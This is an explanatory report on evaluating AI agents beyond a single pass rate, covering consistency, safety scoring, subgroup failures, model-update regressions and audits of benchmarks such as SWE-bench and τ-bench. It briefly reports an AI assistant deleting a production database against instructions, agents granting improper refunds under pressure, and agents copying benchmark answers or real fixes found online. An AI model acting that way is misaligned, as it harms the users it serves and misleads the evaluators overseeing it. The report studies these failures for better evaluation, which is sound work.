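Suppose two suppliers give the airline complete test counts. Each ran one fixed version of its agent five times on each of the same 200 requests, and each agent passed 80% of its 1,000 attempts. Agent A passed 160 requests every time and failed the other 40 every time. Agent B has an 80% chance of passing any request on any attempt. The pass rates are correct and equal, but the airline would have to manage the two agents very differently.

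### Consistent and erratic agents

Agent B's chance of passing one request five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Requests passed at least once in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |
| Requests passed in all five attempts | 80% | 33% |

The second row is pass@5. The third row is a different measure, pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer service agents. It is the probability that k independent attempts at an item all succeed, averaged over the items. If pᵢ is the chance of success on item i, then

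pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ over all items.

The estimate works as it does for pass@k, except that every attempt in a group has to succeed. For an item with c successes in n attempts, it is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With four successes in five attempts, both attempts succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate for k = 2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% gives 64%, but this method overestimates on average.

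As with pass@k, the pass rate alone does not determine pass^k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when items differ in difficulty, pass^k is at least the pass rate to the power k. It also can't exceed the pass rate, because an agent that passes k times must pass once. An agent with a pass rate of 80% can therefore have a pass^5 from 33% to 80%, and B and A are the two extremes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers on agents report only the pass rate, often from a single run.

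Real agents fall in between. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in at least one of three attempts on 54% of one set of 48 tasks, but in all three attempts on only 31%.

Agent A is the better choice if the airline can recognize the 40 kinds of request that A fails and send them to staff. Otherwise, customers with those requests will fail however often they try. Agent B's failures are unpredictable, but a customer who notices the mistake and asks again will usually succeed.

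*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran every task five times and scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Agent A would score 1, and agent B's true score is 0.36. All the models had low or modest consistency, even though the researchers set randomness to zero wherever they could.

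They also combined consistency with robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well an agent copes with reworded instructions or failing tools, and predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. The combined score rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks.

An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score, which is a drawback for buyers. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Estimating the score from five runs also overstates consistency, giving B about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. The evidence comes from two benchmarks with one harness each, and it includes only 26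 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

### A refused refund and a deleted database

A pass rate counts every failure equally. Suppose two more agents each fail 40 of the 200 requests. One wrongly refuses 40 refunds, and each refusal takes $10 of staff time to correct. The other wrongly refuses 39 refunds and once deletes the booking database, which costs $500,000. The first agent's failures cost $400 and the second's cost $500,390. Rabanser and colleagues mention a real case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

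They measure safety by having a language model look for broken rules in each run, such as an unauthorized change to a booking, and rate how serious each one is. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. The score is

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

Rabanser and colleagues leave this safety score out of their overall average and treat safety as a separate hard requirement, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still look good. But the safety score has a milder form of the same problem. An agent with a serious violation in 1% of runs and an agent with a minor violation in 4% of runs both score 0.99. Readers can tell them apart only if the report gives the number of violations at each severity level. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund,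 and severe violations were rare.

Ordinary test items are unlikely to reveal rare but serious failures. If an agent deletes something important once in 1,000 requests, a test with 200 requests has an 82% chance of missing it. The airline would need separate test items that give the agent the ability to delete records and an apparent reason to do so.

### Customers who bear more than their share

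Failures can also fall mainly on one group of customers. Suppose an agent passes 155 of 180 ordinary requests (86%) but only 5 of 20 requests for a wheelchair (25%). Its overall pass rate is still 80%.

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a 2023 policy article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues cite a real system that classified faces as male or female. It was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

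They argue that an average hides where a system fails and depends on decisions nobody has defended. A simple average gives every task equal weight. In BIG-bench, which has more than 200 tasks, understanding sports counts as much as causal reasoning. The average also depends on which items the test includes. If the airline's test had no wheelchair requests, the same agent would score 86%.

Burnell and colleagues recommend that developers break scores down by features that might affect performance, and also publish the result for every item. A breakdown covers only the categories the developers thought of, but other researchers can use the individual results to look for patterns the developers missed. For example, researchers found that one image classifier recognized ships and horses partly by the background or by watermarks. An AI system for breast cancer screening was better overall than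 six radiologists, but missed several cancers that all six had found. Seeing those errors would give a hospital a reason to use both the system and its radiologists, when the averages alone might lead it to replace the radiologists.

### Systems that fail together

The same data show whether a second system would be a useful backup. Suppose the airline uses a second agent to retry every request that its first agent fails, and each has a pass rate of 80%. If their failures are unrelated, 4% of requests will fail with both agents. If they fail the same requests, 20% will fail with both and the second agent adds nothing.

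Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, looked for shared failures in medicine. They gave seven consumer AI systems 32 real patient cases, nearly all with an X-ray or other image, and compared the answers with what had happened to each patient. The lead author, an orthopaedic surgeon, graded all 224 answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Only 47 answers passed. The best systems passed eight cases and the worst passed five, a difference too small to support a ranking.

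All seven systems failed the same 11 cases. The systems failed so often that they would have shared about six such failures even if each had failed independently at its observed rate. Pairs of systems had the same verdict 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% if failures were independent.

Most of the systems also chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second vendor's system is not really a second opinion. Their design probably strengthens the pattern, since they picked cases with a feature likely to mislead and took several of the wrong options from answers the systems had given to open questions. The finding is still a good reason not to treat agreement between systems on hard cases as confirmation.

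A pass can also hide a failure, as in one case where the written history was designed to contradict the image. All seven systems chose the correct option, but three had misread the image, so only four, or 57%, had reached the answer soundly. A grader that checked only the chosen option would have recorded 100%. With another patient, the same misreading might lead to the wrong treatment.

ClinEdge does not measure everyday error rates, as Sharma and colleagues warn. Each system answered each case once, and no physicians took the test for comparison. The authors may also offer evaluation on the unpublished cases as a service to AI developers, which gives them an interest in the benchmark's success.

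### What breaks when the model is replaced

Item-level data are especially useful when a supplier replaces a model. Suppose the airline's old agent passes 160 of 200 requests and the new one passes 170. The new agent may have fixed ten requests and broken none, or fixed 30 and broken 20. In the second case, customers and staff will find that 20 kinds of request they relied on now fail, despite the higher pass rate.

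Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term negative flip for an item that the old model answers correctly and the new one doesn't. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of items the old model answers correctly. In the second case, the rate would be 20 out of 160, or 12.5%.

Comparing a single run of each version can be misleading, because an erratic agent's results flip even when the agent hasn't changed. If the airline ran agent B twice, about 20% of the requests it passed the first time would fail the second time. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, dealt with this by running each of 900 items 50 times on each of three OpenAI models. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its pass rate changed by at least 20 points and the change was statistically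 significant after correcting for the large number of items.

| Upgrade | Test | Net change (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
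| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

They also compared GPT-5.4 directly with GPT-5.6 Sol. In all nine comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol did reliably better on some items and reliably worse on others. To check for false alarms, they randomly swapped the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, which flagged essentially no items.

Xu and Wu then drew one run per item and model at random. Across the nine comparisons, 175 items went from correct to wrong, but only 87 of these were reliably worse over 50 runs. In total, 202 items were reliably worse, so the single runs missed 115 of them. A developer who can't run every item 50 times could rerun only the items that flipped, which would remove most false alarms but not recover the missed regressions.

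How much a regression matters depends on whether software or a person reads the output. On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 when the grader required the exact format, but only 0.04 points below when it allowed small deviations. Upgrading could break software that reads the output, while a human reader would notice almost nothing.

These percentages are probably higher than on an average workload. Xu and Wu chose tests with many items that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, because an item that every model always passes can't reveal a change. They rejected MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond for this reason. They also studied only one company's models.

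Regressions inside a system may also never affect its users. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined systems that search for relevant passages and then use them to answer a question. When the researchers replaced the search component with BGE, 143 questions no longer had a relevant passage among the top ten results. The final answer got worse on only 24, largely because the system was already answering 119 of the 143 wrongly.

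### Sorting failures by cause

The airline's staff can read 40 failed attempts, but nobody wants to read thousands. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, use language models to explain failures and sort them into groups:

1. The program adapts a task from an existing benchmark and runs an agent on it. If the agent fails, a language model writes down the wrong or missing action, the stage at which it happened, the condition that triggered it and what the agent should have done.
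2. For some failures, the program builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the subject, data or file format. If the same agent repeats the mistake in at least two thirds of three or more sibling tasks, the program labels it as agent behaviour.
3. It turns each explanation into a list of numbers, so that it can calculate how similar two explanations are. It links very similar pairs and asks a language model about many of the doubtful ones.
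4. Chains of links can join failures that have little in common. The program therefore splits a group unless the average similarity among its members is higher, by a set margin, than the similarity between any member and any failure outside it.
5. A language model writes a description of each group. It has to fit every member and none of the 15 most similar failures outside the group.

ProbeAgent's groups are far more specific than ordinary categories. Of 961 failures, 264 fell into a fixed category for incomplete work, and ProbeAgent divided these among 163 groups. In one group, agents planned an action but never carried it out. In another, which needs a different fix, they kept researching until the run ended and never created the required file.

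The full collection had 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness. ProbeAgent sorted them into 565 groups, but most of these groups (361) contained only one failure, and only 27 included failures from more than one combination.

Those descriptions seem fairly accurate. Two people compared 30 failures with the descriptions the program had assigned to them and with similar descriptions from other groups. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of the others. This tests how well a description fits a particular failure, but doesn't establish that the agent tends to fail that way.

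The evidence that the mistakes recur is much weaker. Of the 119 explanations that reached sibling testing, 94 had the required three or more sibling tasks. For 20 of these 94, the mistake recurred often enough to count as agent behaviour, and for 48 it never recurred. Some of those 48 explanations may have been wrong, while others may have described a real mistake that depended on the original task or on chance. Only 33 of the 565 groups are linked to a confirmed recurring mistake.

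One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, built the tasks, explained the failures, judged the pairs and wrote the descriptions. It also did the checks that produced the reported 88.5% agreement on failures kept out of the grouping, so that figure partly measures the model's consistency with itself. Raising the margin in step 4 from 0.02 to 0.05 increases the number of groups from 565 to 659. In a manual check of 20 test environments, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous format requirement, so some recorded failures may have been caused by the environment rather than the agent.

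The airline could use output like this as a list of problems to investigate. It should not use the group sizes to estimate how common each problem is, because ProbeAgent searches for new kinds of failure rather than sampling tasks at random.

### Decisions, anecdotes and false patterns

A manager deciding whether to launch an agent may reasonably want one number, and the right number depends on the decision. The agent that passes 86% of ordinary requests and 25% of wheelchair requests would pass about 85% overall at an airline where 1% of requests involve wheelchairs. At a travel agency for disabled passengers, where 30% do, it would pass about 68%. Each company can calculate its own figure from the breakdown, but not from the published 80% alone. A manager can also weight failures by the harm they cause and set a separate limit on severe ones, and still get a clear yes or no.

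Individual failures can mislead for the opposite reason, because people remember a vivid case however rare it is. Reporting how many items were tested and rerunning the failed item can correct for this. If agent A fails a request once, it will fail all five reruns, whereas agent B has a 0.03% chance of doing so.

Breakdowns create another risk, because small groups produce extreme results by chance. Suppose an agent passes 13 of 20 wheelchair requests, or 65%, and 147 of the other 180, or 82%. A gap of 17 points looks like discrimination. But the standard error for the wheelchair requests alone is

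√(0.65 × 0.35 / 20) = 0.107,

or almost 11 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 86%. A Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from 43% to 82%. The interval for the gap between the two groups runs from about −5 to +38 points. The airline can't conclude from this that the agent is worse at wheelchair requests, or that it treats them equally well.

Twenty items are enough to detect a very large difference. If the agent passes 5 of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 47%, far below the pass rate for ordinary requests.

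When a report splits results into many groups, at least one is likely to look worrying by chance. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing each request and the airline splits its 200 items into ten groups of 20, the chance that at least one group scores 65% or lower is about 60%.

In Xu and Wu's results by subject, GPT-5.4 scored 54.5% on military science, GPT-5.5 scored 27% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43%. The test had only four military science questions. With 50 runs each, the scores for those four questions are fairly precise, but four questions can't represent the subject. On the 135 engineering questions, the score changed by 3.8 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and by almost nothing from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

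Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this risk, as well as the work of labelling every item. They advise testers to include many varied items, choose the important features in advance where possible and correct for the number of comparisons. The airline could decide before the test to examine wheelchair requests separately, and write enough of them. At a pass rate of about 65%, it would need around 140 to bring the margin of error down to eight percentage points. If it notices the gap only after the test, it can collect new requests and base its conclusion on those instead of the original 20.

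## How do failure cases show whether the test is sound?

When the airline's staff read the 40 requests that an agent failed, they may find that some of its answers were right. A grader can produce these false failures when the reference answer is wrong, the instructions are ambiguous, or the checking program accepts only one of several good solutions. The opposite error is a false pass, where the grader marks a wrong or illegitimate answer correct. Reading failures is an efficient way to find false failures, especially with a strong system, but it can't reveal false passes.

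### Why faulty items collect among the failures

Suppose 10 of the airline's 200 items, or 5%, are scored so that every answer fails, even a correct one. Every agent fails these 10, so a better agent can reduce its failures only on the other 190.

An agent that is right on 60% of the sound items fails 76 of them. It has 86 failures, and 10 of these, or about 12%, come from the faulty items. An agent that is right on 95% of the sound items fails 9.5 of them on average. It has 19.5 failures, and about 51% come from the faulty items.

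In general, if q is the share of faulty items and a is the system's accuracy on sound ones, then

share of failures that fall on faulty items = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − a)).

| Accuracy on sound items | Reported pass rate | Share of failures on faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 12% |
| 80% | 76% | 21% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

The staff would have to read eight or nine of the weaker agent's failures to find one faulty item, but only two of the stronger agent's.

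Not every failure on a faulty item is a false failure, because the agent may have been wrong anyway. If each agent is as accurate on the faulty items as on the others, false failures make up 7% of the weaker agent's failures and 49% of the stronger agent's.

### Audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 items from bugs that the developers of open-source Python projects have already fixed. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a set of changes to the code, called a patch. The grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some came with the developers' fix, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

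OpenAI created this set in 2024 to remove faulty items from an older one. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 problems survived. Many faults survived too, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

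- In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. In one case, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned. A correct patch that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the developers had fixed three bugs at once and their tests covered all three.
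- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because every model it probed could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from training.

The 59.4% figure covers only problems that o3 often failed. Faults of this kind should be much rarer among the other 362. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had earlier checked 40 of the 85 problems that none of the top five systems solved, and judged 14 invalid. They judged strictly to get an upper limit, and estimated that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's audit found at least 16%. The two teams examined different problems and used different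 standards, so part of the gap may come from reviewers disagreeing about what makes a problem unfair.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. By July it had audited this one too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the procedure. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for 731 tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks:

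- AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five engineers examined each task and formed a view before looking at the automatic analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30%. Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

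Models can pass some broken tasks. Leading models scored up to 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with this score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. On others, a model may happen to choose the details that the tests require, or may remember them from training.

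### Errors in mathematics and customer service tests

Specialists wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but many still contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, says that all the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed much the same.

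In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a case much like the airline's. In τ-bench Airline, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The researchers first searched records from 13 models for two warning signs: tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded, and tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They used these to write instructions for two language models, which judged whether each agent's result should have counted as correct. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

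They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a booking that the policy said it could not cancel.
- Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as a request to cancel a reservation without saying which one.
- Eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

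When the researchers excluded the 25 faulty tasks, half of the total, the average pass^5 (the chance that five attempts at a task all succeed) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the faulty tasks must therefore have been only about 1.6%.

The evidence that the tasks were faulty is the specific error the researchers documented in each one, which other people can check. The rise in the average is not proof, because dropping the 25 tasks with the lowest pass^5 would have raised it at least as much even if every task had been sound.

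A team at Amazon had independently reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, including 20 that both flagged. The language models flagged more tasks, 35 and 33. These included nearly all of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues had confirmed by hand, but roughly a third of the models' flags were for tasks that the researchers considered sound. The models would help the airline choose which tasks to read, but it shouldn't let them delete tasks without a human check.

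Failures can also expose faults outside the test items. In cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected from other groups, installing missing Python packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10%, and overly strict limits on numerical answers led testers to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17% on a test of reproducing research results. In another cybersecurity test, the grader counted refusals as failures, so the score understated what the model could do.

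Even with the faulty tasks removed, the score is an incomplete guide to how well an agent would do the job. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press the agent to break its policy. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to find every case where an agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but a difference that large would matter to an airline, because its customers will soon learn that persistence works.

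### Why an audit of failures can only raise the score

Suppose the airline's staff read all 40 failures and find that 8 of the answers were correct. They change these marks, and the agent's pass rate rises from 80% to 84%. Nobody reads the 160 passes, 16 of which are wrong. The agent's real success rate is

(160 − 16 + 8) / 200 = 76%.

The audit therefore made the score less accurate. The score was 4 points too high before the audit, when the two kinds of error partly cancelled, and it is now 8 points too high. The staff also trust it more because they have checked it.

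When an audit reviews only failed runs, every correction turns a failure into a pass or removes it from the count, so the score can only stay the same or rise, even if every reviewer is honest and careful. The instructions that Kirgis and colleagues published for their language models have this limitation, because the first step sets aside any run that the benchmark did not mark as a failure.

Choosing items by their failures also skews an audit towards finding tests that are too strict, because tests that are too lenient produce passes. In OpenAI's audit of the problems that o3 often failed, most of the faults were overly strict tests. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks, many of which had tests that barely checked the required behaviour. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address,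 but both of its tests still supplied an email address. Another had a test that passed only if the software gave the wrong answer. The author relied on Claude for much of the analysis, so some individual verdicts may be mistaken.

### Patches that pass but do not work

The largest study of false passes on SWE-bench Verified re-examined 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. They came from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, used a language model to write stricter tests in several steps:

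1. Write new tests for the reported problem, then loosen any that depend on incidental details of the original developers' fix.
2. Find the lines of code that affect the fix or depend on it, and add tests for those that no test runs yet.
3. Write altered versions of the original fix that still pass the benchmark's own tests. Have three language models vote on whether each version is correct.
4. Add tests that reject the wrong versions, and loosen any test that rejects a correct one.

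One of the problems required Django to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only passwords that were already text. The new tests also used other types, such as numbers, and 25 patches that had passed the original test failed because they didn't convert the password to text.

The stricter tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The agents' scores fell by 14.56 points on average. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, most either had faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem.

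Stricter tests can also create false failures. When Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 problems, they found that the tests for 53 problems rejected valid fixes. They corrected these tests before calculating the figures above. If they had left those 53 problems out instead, the average fall would have been 11.2 points, a more cautious but still large estimate. Some of the remaining cases are a matter of judgment. If a bug report doesn't mention numeric passwords, reviewers may disagree about whether a test for them is a fair check of a competent fix or a hidden requirement of the kind OpenAI objected to.

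This study re-examined only patches that had passed, so it could only lower scores, which is the opposite bias from an audit of failures. OpenAI's audit shows that the same benchmark also rejected good patches. In the most extreme case, if the leading agent had written correct patches for all 82 problems that OpenAI judged faulty and the benchmark had rejected every one, counting them as passes would raise the agent's score back to 78.6%, almost exactly where it started. The true score is probably between the study's lowered score and 78.6%, but neither audit is enough to determine it. A benchmark's average may be about right even when the grader is wrong about a third of the items, but anyone who uses the individual results will be misled.

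The data company Datacurve tried to measure how often SWE-bench Pro accepts wrong solutions and rejects correct ones. It took 30 random tasks from the benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the task. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), the benchmark accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that about a third of the verdicts were incorrect. That is roughly the sum of the two rates, which suggests that both are shares of all attempts. In that case, the models' real success rate would be about 15 points higher than the reported one.

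Datacurve picked tasks at random and checked passes as well as failures, which is a better design than auditing failures alone. But Datacurve makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1%. It also used a language model as the judge, and 30 tasks are a small sample, however many attempts the models make at each.

### Correct code that developers would not accept

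A patch can solve the reported problem and still be unusable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and almost all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR asked the maintainers whether they would accept each patch but did not tell them which patches came from an AI system.

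The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the model patches that passed the benchmark. Approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than benchmark scores.

The maintainers rejected half of the passing patches, but only some of those were false passes, meaning that they failed to solve the problem or broke other code. The maintainers rejected the others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the benchmark was never meant to test. Those patches deserved to pass, but the score still overstates how much work the model would save the maintainers.

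METR doesn't claim the models can't write acceptable patches. A human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch, while the models had only one attempt. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

To simplify the calculation, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 patches covering 27 problems, and only one problem (3.7%) had a valid patch that the tests had rejected. This figure is not directly comparable to OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of its audited problems were faulty. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether maintainers would accept particular patches that had failed the tests, and even good patches often fell short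 of the maintainers' standards. METR's sample was also small and not random. Treating it as random gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 18%.

### Sampling the passes

Testers who want an accurate score have to check a random sample of passes as well as the failures. Let P be the reported pass rate, f the share of checked passes that turn out to be wrong, and g the share of checked failures that turn out to be correct. The corrected score is

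P × (1 − f) + (1 − P) × g.

For the airline, P is 80%, f is 10% and g is 20%. The corrected score is 72% + 4% = 76%.

If the staff check all 40 failures but only 60 of the 160 passes, sampling adds a margin of error of about 5 points to the usual uncertainty about whether the 200 items represent the airline's customers. Even if all 60 checked passes were correct, up to about 5% of the passes could still be false.

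When an agent's pass rate is high, checking the passes matters more for estimating its real score. An agent that passes 190 of 200 items scores 95%. If 10% of those passes were graded wrongly, the real score is 9.5 points lower, while the same error rate among the failures would raise it by only half a point. Reviewers tend to read the ten failures and ignore the 190 passes, so they spend nearly all their effort where it can change the score least. The failures are still the best place to look for faulty items, as the first table in this section shows.

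Reviewers should judge each attempt without knowing whether it passed, because they may otherwise look for excuses for the failures and accept the passes without checking them. For an agent, they also need to see how it reached the result. Kirgis and colleagues describe web agents that found the benchmark's answers online and copied them, and coding agents that found the real fix in a later version of the project's code. The final answers were correct, so a stricter test of the output would not have caught these agents.

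A pass on a faulty item can reveal contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description did not explicitly call for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, and a guess that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. An audit of only the model's failures would have missed this, one of the clearest signs of contamination.

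### When testers delete what strong models fail

Deleting faulty test items is the simplest way to deal with them, but it can favour whichever system the testers used to find them.

Suppose all 200 of the airline's items are sound, and agents X and Y each pass 160. Their mistakes are unrelated, so they fail only about 8 of the same items. The staff read only X's 40 failures, because X comes from their usual supplier, and wrongly delete 10 of those items as unfair. Y had passed about 8 of the 10. On the remaining 190 items, X passes 160, or 84%, and Y passes 152, or 80%. The agents are equally good, but X now scores 4 points higher because the staff read only its failures.

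The same bias can arise even when the reviewers make no mistakes. If the staff read only X's failures, they will find the items that wrongly reject X's answers but miss those that wrongly reject only Y's. OpenAI chose its 138 problems based on its own model's results, so its audit could have missed faults that affected only other companies' models. The harm is limited because OpenAI did not publish a new ranking based on the audit.

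Deleting items on which strong models do worse than weak ones is riskier still. This pattern can be a sign of a flawed item, since a stronger model may give a good answer that the item's author didn't think of. But stronger models do sometimes get worse, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on some of Xu and Wu's instruction-following items. If the makers of a test removed every such item, the test could never reveal a regression.

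Deleting requests can also make a test easier. Difficult requests tend to involve exceptions and unclear instructions, so reviewers are more likely to find something wrong with them. If the airline deletes every request that reviewers flag, the remaining test will measure little of how its agent handles the cases that give its staff the most trouble.

Repairing an item avoids part of this problem, and Epoch repaired far more FrontierMath problems than it removed. The airline can reduce the bias further by having reviewers judge the request, the policy and the expected answer before they see which agents failed. The reviewers should also apply the same rules to a random sample of items that every agent passed. If they reject these items as often as the failed ones, their standards are probably too strict, or the test has faults that the failures did not reveal.

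### Do published failures lead to better evaluations?

No controlled study seems to have tested whether evaluations that publish their failure cases are better than those that don't. The audits show that people who read failures find faulty items, but not that publishing failures leads to more corrections or that the corrected scores better predict performance in real use. Kirgis and colleagues present their work on τ-bench as a case study, and it has no comparison group.

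A simple comparison of existing benchmarks that publish failures with those that don't would be misleading. People who publish failures may be more careful in other ways, so their tests might have been better anyway. But outsiders can find more errors in a test they can inspect, so a benchmark with 25 known faults may be more reliable than one with none if nobody has been able to look for faults in the second.

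The indirect evidence favours publishing passes as well as failures. Because the leaderboard's results were open to inspection, Brand and Denain could identify the problems that no leading system solved. Yu and colleagues found that about a fifth of the passing patches were doubtful, which nobody outside could have discovered if the agents' developers had released only their failures. When findings circulate poorly, reviewers can also repeat each other's work. Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis of τ-bench that the Amazon team had already found many of the same errors.

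Benchmark makers could test, with little effort, whether publishing complete records of attempts helps outsiders find faulty items. Before releasing a test, they could plant known errors in some items, then publish complete records of the attempts for a random half of the items and only the scores for the rest. After six months, they could compare how many planted errors outsiders had reported in each half, and how many sound items outsiders had wrongly reported as faulty.

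## What should a failure report contain, and how can it be published?

A failure report should be brief but detailed enough to check. It should give the number of failures of each kind, explain how reviewers found and labelled them, and include a few examples. Publishing the full records makes the report easier for outsiders to verify, but it also reveals the test items, so they can no longer serve as a held-out test.

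### From a question to a count

A failure report is based on logs, the full records of what an AI system received, did and produced. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get from logs to a count. Kirgis and colleagues, who used log analysis to find the faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline, offer four principles that fit the same sequence of steps. In the table below, a scanner is a program that searches many logs for one pattern. It may be a simple word search or a language model that follows a rubric, a written procedure for assigning labels.

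| Step (Dubois) | Principle (Kirgis) | What the airline does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose | Choose what the analysis should establish | Asks why its agent fails customers |
| Prepare the logs | Confirm that nothing essential is missing | Saves every instruction, action, tool reply and grading decision |
| Explore the logs | | Reads some failures and some passes |
| Refine the question | | Asks how often the agent misreads the refund policy |
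| Develop a scanner | Write a rubric | Defines a misreading, with examples |
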